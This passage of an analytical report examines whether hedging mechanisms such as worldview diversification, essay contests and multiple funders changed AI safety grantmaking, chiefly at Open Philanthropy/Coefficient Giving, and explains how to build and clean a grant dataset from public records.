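# Measuring whether hedging mechanisms changed AI safety funding

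## The funders, the money and the attempts to hedge

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, for instance through misuse or through systems that act against their operators' intentions. Companies and governments pay for some of it, and much of the rest depends on a handful of philanthropic funders. The largest by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. This giving rests on judgments about how likely an AI catastrophe is, whether grants can make one less likely, and how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist, and informed people disagree about all three.

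Several funders have tried to hedge against the possibility that their basic assumptions are wrong. A hedging mechanism is any arrangement that should limit the damage if they are, such as dividing the budget between rival outlooks or paying critics to challenge the funder's own views. Compared with what the funder would otherwise have given, hedging should change the total, the division between causes or the choice of recipients. Much of the money can be traced through public records, which helps in checking whether it did.

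### Who supplies the money and who decides

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its global health recommendations, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but its money still came from a single source. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organisation worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The staff study a field, look for people and groups worth funding, and recommend grants, which Good Ventures pays for.

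Good Ventures also makes the final decision on the largest choices. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy explained that, to help divide capital between causes, interested staff might each put numbers on the key judgments and discuss where they differed, but only to inform the funders of Good Ventures, who would "make the final call". Any hedge that Open Philanthropy designs for its whole budget is therefore advice to Tuna and Moskovitz, and a shift in the grants can start with them as easily as with the staff. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for that year to GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to an expectation of more money in later years, but also to Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster,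 to which the staff now defer more.

Other donors matter more than they used to. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said they provided about 15% of the funds it raised or directed, and warned that it was becoming wrong to think of it as a single top-down funder. Partners have their own preferences, and money they give to address lead poisoning cannot go to AI. By 2025 these donors supplied more than $200 million of a total above $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 accompanied this shift. The organisation turned its programme areas into funds that outside donors can join, and kept its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

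Several smaller funders work beside it:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds that distribute money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, many of them to individuals and new projects, and began within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of helping others.
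- The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and lasted only from February 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs private funds, whose reports go to the donors and not to the public, as its appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains.

AI safety funding has grown greatly since 2014. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the whole field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two research institutes, and at $6.56 million in 2016. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which its author called a very loose guess. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*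 (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly a hundred times the 2017 forecast for the whole field. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts tried to count money when the work was done and included research inside companies, while Coefficient Giving counts only its own money, at the time it is committed.

Most of the money still comes from Good Ventures. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving's staff, gives the expected amount from Good Ventures in 2026 as about $1 billion, with more from dozens of other funders whom the staff advise. The speed of the rise surprised the people directing it. In his annual letter in March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August alone, his organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

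### Worldviews and two kinds of spending

Most of the hedging is based on the idea of a worldview. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later ran it, used the word for a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview in his sense mixes moral views, factual beliefs and opinions about method.

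His clearest example compares GiveWell's top charity with campaigns against cages for hens. GiveWell estimated at the time that the charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns could give a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. The campaigns therefore do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years are equally valuable, and none if chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way. Better data about either charity would hardly narrow the gap between these conclusions, because nearly all of it comes from the value placed on a chicken.

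In the 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy named three worldviews that it took especially seriously. One places very high value on the long-term future, another focuses on improving human lives over a shorter period, and the third does the same but also counts animals. Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into buckets, each assigned to one worldview and spent by that worldview's standard. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a plain-language version of the plan, compares each bucket to a different person with different values.

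Longtermist spending means grants that a funder judges mainly by their effect on the long-run future. In practice, it goes mostly to AI, biosecurity and building up those fields. Near-term spending means grants that a funder judges mainly by their benefits to people or animals alive now or soon, such as grants for malaria bednets or campaigns for hen welfare.

Both definitions depend on the funder's reasons, but a grant record shows only the recipient, the amount and the cause. The distinction matters for AI grants, though hardly for a malaria charity, and the funder's own labels have changed. Coefficient Giving's current policy page, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews, none of which uses the word "longtermist": global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The worldview on catastrophic risk covers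 both events that could cause extraordinary harm and events that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, so an AI safety grant fits under it whichever danger motivated the person who recommended it.

Each kind of spending also has its own funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which the funder still makes a grant. In global health and wellbeing the bar is a number, which Coefficient Giving lowered in July 2026 from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At the new level, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or, for a health programme, must help to save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent. A lower bar admits grants that would previously have been rejected, so spending can rise even if nobody has changed their mind about which worldview is right. For aims such as reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds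 formal estimates for single grants less helpful, and its staff rely more on judgment and on ranking proposals against each other. No simple comparison can therefore show whether the last dollar spent on AI did more good than the last dollar spent on malaria. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in 2018, when it gave up the single benchmark it had used to decide whether to make a grant or save the money.

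### Why the case for AI safety leaned on the long run

The expected value of a grant is the good it would do if it succeeded, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. A grant that will probably fail can therefore have a higher expected value than one that will probably succeed, if it would do enough good. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Berger described the original case for AI safety to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". In 2016 Karnofsky named AI as a cause on which Open Philanthropy would spend heavily despite thinking it more likely than not that the money would have no impact.

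A catastrophe that ended civilisation would also prevent every later generation from living. Good Ventures expected at least half of its money to go to longtermist causes, citing the extremely large number of future people. Once a funder counts those people, even a minute reduction in the risk can outweigh any benefit to people alive today. Karnofsky reported that some people think the far future is the best focus even if the arguments for it are more than 99% likely to be misguided, because so much is at stake if they are right. He disagreed, because he distrusted calculations built on such poorly grounded numbers and tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable.

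The case for funding AI safety can also be made without counting future generations. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He thought that its misuse or a major accident could be catastrophic for the whole world. Most people now living would still be alive then. If, for illustration, $1 billion of grants lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $1,250 each. On those figures AI safety would be a very good buy even for a funder who gave future generations no weight. But nobody can measure how much grants lower that chance.

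There are two assumptions to hedge, and a funder can hedge one without hedging the other. The first is a moral assumption about how much future people count. The second is an empirical belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that grants can make this less likely. Moving money away from longtermist causes hedges both only if the new spending does not depend on the same belief about AI. Some near-term spending now does depend on it, at least in its timing. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health giving later, and it counts this as a secondary reason to spend its global health money sooner.

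### Four ways to hedge

Dividing the budget is the oldest hedging mechanism and has the most theory behind it. Open Philanthropy calls it worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value. The 2018 plan, for example, had separate buckets and set provisional shares for some of them.

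Karnofsky's argument for splitting money among worldviews is partly arithmetic. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum of money does one unit of good in each of nine and five units in the tenth. Suppose also that returns diminish sharply, so that ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting all ten sums into the best worldview then yields ten units, while giving one sum to each yields fourteen. The advantage of splitting shrinks as the best worldview's lead grows, and on these assumptions it disappears once that worldview is nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky conceded that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. His second argument, from fairness, does not require comparing worldviews on one scale. People with different values, bargaining before they knew which of them would end up rich, might well agree that the rich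 one should spend something on the causes of all the others.

A funder can use a contest to pay outsiders to challenge its assumptions. Open Philanthropy ran one in 2023, with cash prizes for essays relevant to its beliefs about AI risk.

In a review, the funder chooses the question and assigns people to investigate it. In early 2019, Open Philanthropy made it a priority to set up "worldview investigations". Its staff would examine and write down the debatable views that were key to its choice of causes, and seek more debate about them inside and outside the organisation.

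The remaining mechanism is to have several funders, so that one organisation's mistake does not determine what the whole field can do. Coefficient Giving partly supports this by drawing up custom "menus" of grants for donors who want to make the decisions themselves, and in areas where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important. Those donors still choose from grants that its staff have selected. SFF and the LTFF are more independent because they take applications directly and can fund a project that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

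## What a hedging mechanism should do to grant data if it works

The claim that a funder has hedged is compatible with any set of grants until an analyst estimates what the funder would have granted without the hedge. To turn the claim into a prediction, the analyst also has to name the mechanism and its date, choose an outcome to measure, state the direction and rough size of the expected change, and allow for the time that grants take to respond. The analyst should write all of this down before looking at the grants, because a record with hundreds of entries will nearly always contain some change that seems to fit.

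### From a claim to a prediction

Even the date from which to look for an effect can be hard to fix. Open Philanthropy launched its essay contest on AI risk in March 2023 and closed entries on 31 May. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the $225,000 award under August, but Schukraft named the winners on 30 September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). The entries could hardly affect grants before the judges read them, so June 2023 is about the earliest sensible date. A grant made in April cannot count as an effect of the essays, even though the contest was already under way.

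The outcome can be the level of AI safety funding in dollars, its share of the funder's budget, or its makeup, meaning how the money divides among recipients and kinds of work. These can change separately. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, while its total giving grew by more than 50%. If AI had kept a constant share of the total, its funding would have risen to at least $250 million, so a larger share explains at most about $100 million of the $183 million increase. On makeup, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) found $28 million of Open Philanthropy grants for technical research in 2024, up to October, with 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. A hedge that moved money between evaluations and other technical research would change that percentage but not the total.

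Funders rarely say in advance how their grants would change if they changed their minds. The FTX Future Fund came close in September 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered prizes for work that changed the fund's beliefs, and described three ways in which the fund might be wrong. AI might be a "misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more attention, or the fund might be working on the wrong aspects of it. In grant data, correcting these errors would mean less AI funding, more AI funding and a different mix of AI grants, respectively. The fund put the chance of human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's future potential through loss of control at 15%, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any human job cheaply) arrived by 2070. An analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000.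 The fund said that being wrong in any of the three ways would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars", but it did not say how much money a given change in probability would move.

Karnofsky's 2016 guess about diminishing returns, that ten times the money does about twice the good, gives a rough estimate of how much the budget should change. If returns follow a smooth curve, the good done is proportional to *M*^0.3, where *M* is the budget. If the value of the grants is also proportional to the probability of catastrophe *p*, the good done by the last dollar is proportional to *p* × *M*^−0.7. A funder that holds the last dollar to a fixed funding bar must then change its budget in proportion to *p*^1.43. A fall in *p* from 15% to 7% cuts the AI budget by about two-thirds, and a rise to 35% more than triples it. A fall from 15% to about 14.5% cuts the budget by only 5%, and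 few people would notice that small a change in their own views.

Cuts to grants are likely to take longer to appear than increases. In 2018 Open Philanthropy said that it might spread major budget changes, especially cuts, over several years because its specialist staff plan better with stable budgets. Long grants add to the delay. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If every grant ran for three years and a new view affected only renewals, about a third of the budget could respond in the first year. Increases can come much faster. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. An analyst who checks only the year after a contest will therefore tend to catch the effects of alarming arguments and miss those of reassuring ones. For the 2023 contest, a fair test for cuts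 must run until about the end of 2026.

Measuring the contest's effect also requires estimating what Open Philanthropy would have spent on AI without it. In the two years around the contest, Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its annual giving to more than $750 million, more than doubled its staff to about 110 and added five programme areas. An organisation growing that fast could spend a tenth less on AI than it had planned and still report an increase.

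### Testing a dated event and testing a standing policy

For a contest, a commissioned review or the sudden loss of a funder, the natural test is to compare the outcome in the years before the event with the outcome once the delay has passed, then subtract the change over the same years in something the mechanism should not have affected. If AI grants grew by 40% while the funder's other grants grew by 60%, the 20-point gap may be the mechanism's effect. This works only if both would have grown at the same rate without the mechanism. When one funder pays for both, money that leaves AI may go into the comparison group and exaggerate the effect. If $5 million moves from AI to global health, the gap between them changes by $10 million.

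Open Philanthropy set out its reasons for worldview diversification in 2016, when its AI programme was barely under way, so there is no useful earlier period to compare with later grants. A standing policy like this needs a benchmark test instead, comparing the funder's actual split with the split that a funder maximising one measure would have chosen.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy described how a funder that doesn't hedge would work, and called this the "default approach". The funder estimates the value of every grant in a common unit, such as lives improved per dollar, and makes the grant if it would do more good per dollar than the last dollar the funder expects to spend. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance that this approach would put effectively everything into something close to the longtermist worldview, so a near-term share well above zero is a sign of hedging. The 2018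 plan also set aside about 10% of capital for "straightforward charity", in practice GiveWell's recommendations, and the staff would probably recommend topping this up if the rest of the process produced less. If this floor works, straightforward charity should get at least about 10% even when AI looks most attractive.

Recent commitments are nowhere near all-in. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has promised to GiveWell's recommended programmes for 2026 is comparable to its expected AI commitments, and more than twice the $418 million that, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell committed in all of 2025. But a funder with a single measure would not necessarily go all-in either. Karnofsky's arithmetic in 2016 compared backing one worldview with an even split among ten. A maximiser could also choose an uneven split, moving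 money around until the last dollar did equal good everywhere. On the curve used above, the best split among ten worldviews depends on how far ahead the best one is:

| Good done by the best worldview, relative to each of the others, for the same money | Share for the best worldview | Share for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 10% |
| 2 times | 23% | 8.6% |
| 5 times | 53% | 5.3% |
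| 10 times | 75% | 2.8% |
| 100 times | 98.8% | 0.1% |

If a funder's own estimates give its favourite worldview a fivefold lead, it would give that worldview a little over half its money and spread the rest, even with no interest in hedging. That looks much like the split Open Philanthropy proposed as a hedge. The benchmark test can distinguish a hedging funder from a non-hedging one only if the funder's estimates give one worldview a very large lead and returns diminish no faster than on the assumed curve.

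The benchmark also depends on the unit in which the funder measures value. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a funder that sees at least a 10% chance that a chicken counts at least 1% as much as a human, and otherwise counts chickens at nothing. If the funder calculates in human lives, a chicken's expected value is at least 0.1% of a human's, and the funder probably gives a great deal to campaigns for hens because they reach so many animals per dollar. If it calculates in chicken lives, with the same beliefs, it has to allow for the possibility that one human is worth an astronomical number of chickens. That possibility dominates the calculation, so the money goes to helping people. An analyst therefore has to name the unit before working out what a funder with a single measure would have done.

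Open Philanthropy's interest in deals between worldviews makes grant data even harder to interpret. It imagined a deal in which the longtermist buckets might get more than their original share if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within a century seemed to rise above X%, and the near-term buckets might get more if it seemed to fall below Y%. Under such a deal, a growing AI share would mean the hedge was working as intended. Without one, the same growth could mean that the funder had abandoned the hedge without saying so. Open Philanthropy never put numbers to X and Y in that plan, so we can't tell from the size of the AI share which reading is right.

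### Hedges that move no money, and money that moves without them

A hedging mechanism can work without changing any grants. Suppose a funder pays for a review that has a one-in-five chance of contradicting its assumptions, and would change its grants if that happened. The review is worth having, but four times out of five it will confirm the funder's view and the grants will stay the same.

Open Philanthropy (2023) allowed for this in its contest rules. An essay could inform a judge by changing the judge's central estimate of a probability, by changing how the judge spread belief across the possible answers, or by clarifying a concept or disagreement so that the next useful piece of research became obvious, even if no estimate changed. The judges came from both the global health and the longtermist teams, and their starting estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss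 of control, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay could bring the judges' estimates closer together without changing their average or any budget based on it.

Grant spending also changes for reasons other than a hedge. AI commitments more than doubled in 2025, well within the period when the contest could have had an effect. The winning essays were mostly more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, so spending should have fallen if they had persuaded anyone, yet a simple before-and-after comparison would make the increase look like an effect of the contest. Coefficient Giving attributes the urgency of its expansion to shorter forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and to the prospect of new donors, and does not mention the contest.

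This kind of documentary evidence shows what the funder considered and in what order, which totals can't show. Grants look the same when a review confirms the funder's view as when the funder ignores the review, but minutes, published reasoning or a grant write-up can distinguish the two cases. A document can also link a mechanism to a particular grant, which is far stronger evidence than a change in the yearly total that happens to follow the mechanism.

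Funders write most of these documents themselves, though, and they have reasons to appear open-minded. A statement is stronger evidence if it was made before the outcome, as the Future Fund's probability thresholds were, because nobody could have fitted it to the grants afterwards. It is also stronger evidence if it is inconvenient for the person making it. Schukraft, who had announced the contest winners, was asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's thinking. He replied that he would not interpret the entries as collectively moving the judges' views "a ton", whereas an organiser looking for credit would have claimed a larger effect. His answer is also a reason to expect a smaller effect on the grants, though it covers only the judges, and other staff may have read the essays differently.

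### How small a shift the record could show

A mechanism that shifts 5% of a $50 million yearly budget would move $2.5 million. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants have averaged about $1.67 million, so the effect would equal one and a half grants out of about thirty. The yearly totals would change by as much if two grants were made in January instead of December.

The average makes the grants look more even than they are, since the median is only about $257,000 and a few very large grants supply much of the money. A bigger budget does not solve the problem if the largest grants grow too. Five per cent of $1 billion is $50 million, less than a third of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving recently approved for one new research organisation, Resolution.

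In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Vasco Grilo (2022) fitted a straight line to the funder's seven yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. The totals cover the 107 grants that the funder's website listed under potential risks from advanced AI. The line rises by $9.34 million a year, with a standard error of $4.88 million, and accounts for 42% of the variation between years. Its p-value is 0.114, which means that if there were no underlying trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time. Grilo read the result as 90% confidence that the yearly amount had grown, but subtracting a p-value from one does not give the probability that a trend is real. He also found no clear trend in the size of individual grants (p = 0.539).

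With seven points, a slope has to be about 2.57 times its standard error to pass the usual 5% test, and the slope here is 1.91 times its standard error. To pass, the grants would have had to grow by about $12.5 million a year. The 95% range for the true slope runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million. The seven yearly totals therefore don't show at the 5% level that Open Philanthropy's AI funding was growing, let alone that some mechanism had changed its growth.

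Grilo's figures also imply that a typical year's total differs from the line by about $26 million, while his forecasts imply an average yearly total of only about $31 million. For 2022, the line would have predicted about $68 million of AI grants, with a 95% range from below zero to about $155 million. If a hedge had taken effect that year and either halved or doubled the predicted total, the result would still have been inside that range. With totals this scattered, an 80% chance of detecting a lasting shift of $2.5 million in the yearly total would require about 1,700 years of grants before the hedge and as many after it.

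Adding more causes does not help much if each has equally few years of data. A month later, Grilo (2022), in *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted by Open Philanthropy*, fitted the same kind of line to all 27 of the funder's focus areas. Total giving rose by $57.5 million a year, a trend significant at the 5% level. Judging by the fit he reported for each area, only three of the 27 have a trend that is significant at that level, and AI is not one of them. For GiveWell's recommended charities, the obvious comparison group for a test of diversification, the line explains 4% of the variation. The slope for AI was $3.1 million a year, a third of his earlier figure, probably because the funder's downloadable file and its website label the same grants differently.

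Extending the trend line is a poor way to estimate what funding would have been without a hedge. Grilo's forecast for 2025 was $105 million, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected about $70 million. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million that year, though that figure may cover a somewhat broader category. Anyone who used the trend line as the baseline would credit a hedge adopted in 2022 with nearly $250 million of extra AI funding in 2025, regardless of its actual effect.

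Yearly totals can still reveal very large changes. A rise from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026 is far outside the earlier year-to-year variation, although its size doesn't identify the cause. For smaller effects, the makeup of the grants is more useful, because an analyst can count individual grants instead of relying on seven totals. Suppose that none of 107 earlier grants went to one kind of work, such as research by sceptics of AI risk, and that two of the next thirty did. If the funder's habits had not changed, two such grants would both fall among the last thirty only about 5% of the time, and three would do so about 1% of the time. Two average grants come to $3.3 million, close to the shift that would take 1,700 years to detect in the totals. The calculation holds only if the analyst chose the category before looking at the grants, since an analyst who checks enough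 categories will always find a new one.

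## Building a dataset from public grant records

To count grants in a category chosen beforehand, an analyst needs a list in which every grant appears once, under the right cause and in the right year. Nobody publishes such a list for AI safety, so the analyst has to build one from several funders' records. The choices made in building it can change a yearly total by tens of millions of dollars, which is more than many hedges would change it.

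### Obtaining the records

Open Philanthropy's old website had a single database for all causes, with five fields: title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. Visitors could download it as one file, and DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* offers a copy with the same columns. Each fund now has its own database, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, so the analyst has to collect the entries fund by fund. From 2012 to mid-2025, staff also wrote a short summary page for most grants. These pages are worth saving because some state how many years a grant covers, which isn't in the database.

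Good Ventures has its own list of largely the same grants as Open Philanthropy's records. It is useful as a check, but adding it to those records would count the same money twice.

The smaller funders' records are less uniform. SFF publishes recommendations after each round. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, lists those from the mid-2026 rounds as expected between September and November, so some of the money may not be paid out until 2027. The LTFF's grants are in the database of EA Funds, which runs the fund. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains that the database replaced written reports in which the fund managers had given their reasons. Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to individual "regrantors" who choose the recipients, and *Regranting in 2026* links to a public dashboard of all their grants.

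| Records | What an entry contains | How to obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Title, organisation, focus area, amount, date | A database for each fund; copies of the old single file |
| Good Ventures | Title, grantee, focus area, month, amount | List on its website |
| SFF | Organisation, amount, purpose, donor, round | Recommendations on its website |
| LTFF | Fund, project summary, grantee, amount, quarter | EA Funds database, also as a file |
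| Manifund | Project, regrantor, amount, date | Public dashboard and project pages |
| FTX Future Fund | Recipient, amount, purpose, area | Archived copies of its former website |

None of these records has a standard field for a grant's term or the amount paid so far. The data standard of 360Giving, a British organisation that helps funders publish their grants, has fields for planned dates and the amount disbursed, and a code for grants that the recipient will pass on to others. An analyst can add the same columns and fill them in by hand, starting with the largest grants.

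Saving a dated copy of every record is also important. Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund and promises to maintain the fund's page only until the end of 2026. Funders also revise old entries. Longterm Wiki, an independent site that copies grant records, reproduces one such entry in *AI Safety Support*. The entry shows $444,000, but its text describes three grants totalling $408,971 and mentions an update to the amount in September 2025. An analyst who downloaded the data before that update would get a different total for the same year than one who downloaded it afterwards.

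### Grants that appear late or never

Coefficient Giving usually publishes an entry within a few months of making the grant, though it sometimes waits for the recipient's announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* also mentions delays from a backlog. Totals for the most recent months in any downloaded copy are therefore too low, and a chart that runs up to the download date may show a decline that never happened. Some delays are much longer. In December 2023, the EA Funds database showed $4.8 million of grants from its global health fund for 2022 and none for 2023. After a later update, it showed $11 million for 2022 and $3.4 million for 2023.

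An analyst can either drop the latest months or scale them up. Scaling requires comparing two copies of the records, made some months apart, to see how much the totals for older months grew. It also assumes that the reporting delay stays the same, which is doubtful for a funder whose grants are multiplying. Dropping the last six months loses some information but is safer.

Public records omit some grants. Open Philanthropy withheld a few because the recipients had asked for privacy, or because publicity could endanger them or help their opponents prepare on a contentious political issue. The last reason applies more to lobbying for AI regulation than to laboratory research, so the published grants probably understate both total funding and the share that goes to policy work. Longview's private funds have no public list of grants.

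Missing grants barely affect a comparison over time if the missing share is constant. But if Open Philanthropy withheld more grants as AI became more political, published AI funding would have grown more slowly than actual funding, and an analyst could mistake the difference for a hedge. The best check is to compare the sum of the entries with the funder's announced total, although the two can also differ because they use different categories. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which adds up Coefficient Giving's public entries, notes that the amount of unpublished AI safety grants is unknown. Funders could disclose that amount without naming anyone. The Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the LTFF, plans to leave private grants out of its database but include them in its aggregated reports, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

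### Counting each dollar once

Good Ventures' list includes $5.03 million to EA Funds in December 2023 for "Regranting and Operations Support". EA Funds lists its own grants in a separate database, so an analyst who adds the two sets of records counts some of that money twice.

The money can also pass through additional funders. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the fund's remaining balance, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant process. The rest will seed the Transformative AI Fund. A dollar that Open Philanthropy gave to the LTFF years ago could therefore appear again in the data as a Lightcone Commons grant in 2026. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also contributing to that round, so its grants could overlap with their other records.

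Analysts can avoid double counting by deleting transfers between funders and counting each dollar at only one end of the chain. Counting it at the first funder is better for testing whether that funder changed its allocation. To test whether having more funders changed who received money, the analyst should count it at the last funder, which chose the recipient. Some transfers can't be separated from the rest of a grant. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a small regranting budget within Resolution's grant but does not give its size.

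Ordinary duplicates can be hard to recognise. Good Ventures' list has two $500,000 grants to the Center for Responsible Food Business with identical titles, one in November 2023 and one in February 2024. They could be two instalments or the same grant entered twice. Also in November 2023, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, received $2.64 million through one organisation and $733,000 through another. Both of these entries are almost certainly real. A rule that deletes entries with similar titles within a month of each other would remove one of the MATS grants, while a rule that looks for identical amounts within a month would miss the possible duplicate in the Food Business grants.

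Open Philanthropy also lists some grants together. One of its pages covers four grants to Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, totalling $9.42 million. Treating them as one grant does not affect total funding, but it changes the number of grants and their average size. Tests that count grants therefore need a fixed unit, such as all the money approved for one recipient in one month.

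The dataset needs a separate table for recipients' names because organizations merge and change names. For example, Timaeus, an alignment research group that Manifund's regrantors helped start, has merged into Resolution, which was previously called Sequent. Individuals are also hard to track. In 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages, which makes it difficult to tell whether two funders supported the same person.

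Researchers can detect double counting by checking a dataset against recipients' own figures. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, secured from all its funders in 2025. A dataset that shows FAR.AI receiving $60 million that year has probably counted its largest grant twice.

Investments belong in a separate column because the investor may get the money back. The Future Fund listed investments alongside its grants, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that funds AI safety, also makes both. If the analyst includes investments, they should be recorded at the price paid. Using their current value would make funding appear to rise with the market even if nobody had made a new funding decision.

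Good Ventures' list counts the prize money from Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest as AI funding, with no grantee. A test of whether the contest changed AI grants should exclude these prizes, since they are the cost of the hedge.

### Deciding what counts as AI safety

The easiest method is to use the funder's own labels, but they can be badly wrong. Grilo took his 107 AI grants from Open Philanthropy's website because only three grants in the downloadable file carried the AI label. An analyst who had filtered the file would have missed about 97% of the grants and seen no sign of the mistake there. An analyst can catch this by counting the entries under each label on the website and in the file before adding up any money. The analyst can then match grants between the two by title, organisation and amount, and take the labels from the website.

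Funders also rename and merge their categories. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces a grant under the heading "Navigating Transformative AI", Coefficient Giving's current name for the programme, but the text below it still uses the old name. If one category falls to zero in the same month as another jumps by a similar amount, a change of label is the most likely explanation. If other programmes take over the Forecasting Fund's grants after it ends, AI funding may appear to grow even though the same kind of work continues.

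The largest problem is field-building, meaning training, student groups, office space and other support that brings people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy funded much of this under "Global Catastrophic Risks" or "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", labels that also cover work on other dangers and on effective altruism in general. The London Initiative for Safe AI received $237,000 under the AI label in November 2023 and $821,000 for its coworking space under the catastrophic-risk label four months later. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a training programme for alignment engineers under the capacity-building label. Research can also be labelled this way. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus* lists $1.56 million for alignment research under catastrophic risks, although its text places the funding in the AI programme.

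Good Ventures' list for September 2023 to March 2024, as it stood in April 2024, shows how much depends on the definition:

| What counts as AI safety | Total over seven months |
|---|---|
| Entries with the AI label | $31.7 million |
| Also catastrophic-risk entries whose title or recipient clearly concerns AI | $38.6 million |
| Also all other catastrophic-risk entries | $69.8 million |

The broadest definition gives a total more than twice that of the narrowest, and the gap varies over time. In December 2023, no grants were labelled as AI, but about $11 million was listed under catastrophic risks, including $679,000 for AI alignment groups around Harvard and MIT. The narrow definition leaves out training for AI researchers, while the broad one includes $3.1 million for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that studied how to do the most good. A single building can also affect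 the total. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building grants include $23.2 million for an event venue, about fourteen times its average AI safety grant.

Reading each grant's title and summary gives the most accurate classification, but it involves judgment. The person classifying the grants should not see their dates, so that a belief about when a hedge took effect can't influence the result. A second person should independently classify a sample to show how often two readers disagree. The analyst should publish results for both a narrow and a broad definition of AI safety. If a hedge seems to work under only one definition, the apparent effect may come from how the grants were classified.

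### Choosing a date rule

Most public grant databases record commitments, which are the amounts a funder approves in a given year. They don't record payments, which the funder often makes over several later years. A three-year grant therefore appears entirely in its first year, and the recipient seems to get nothing in the next two.

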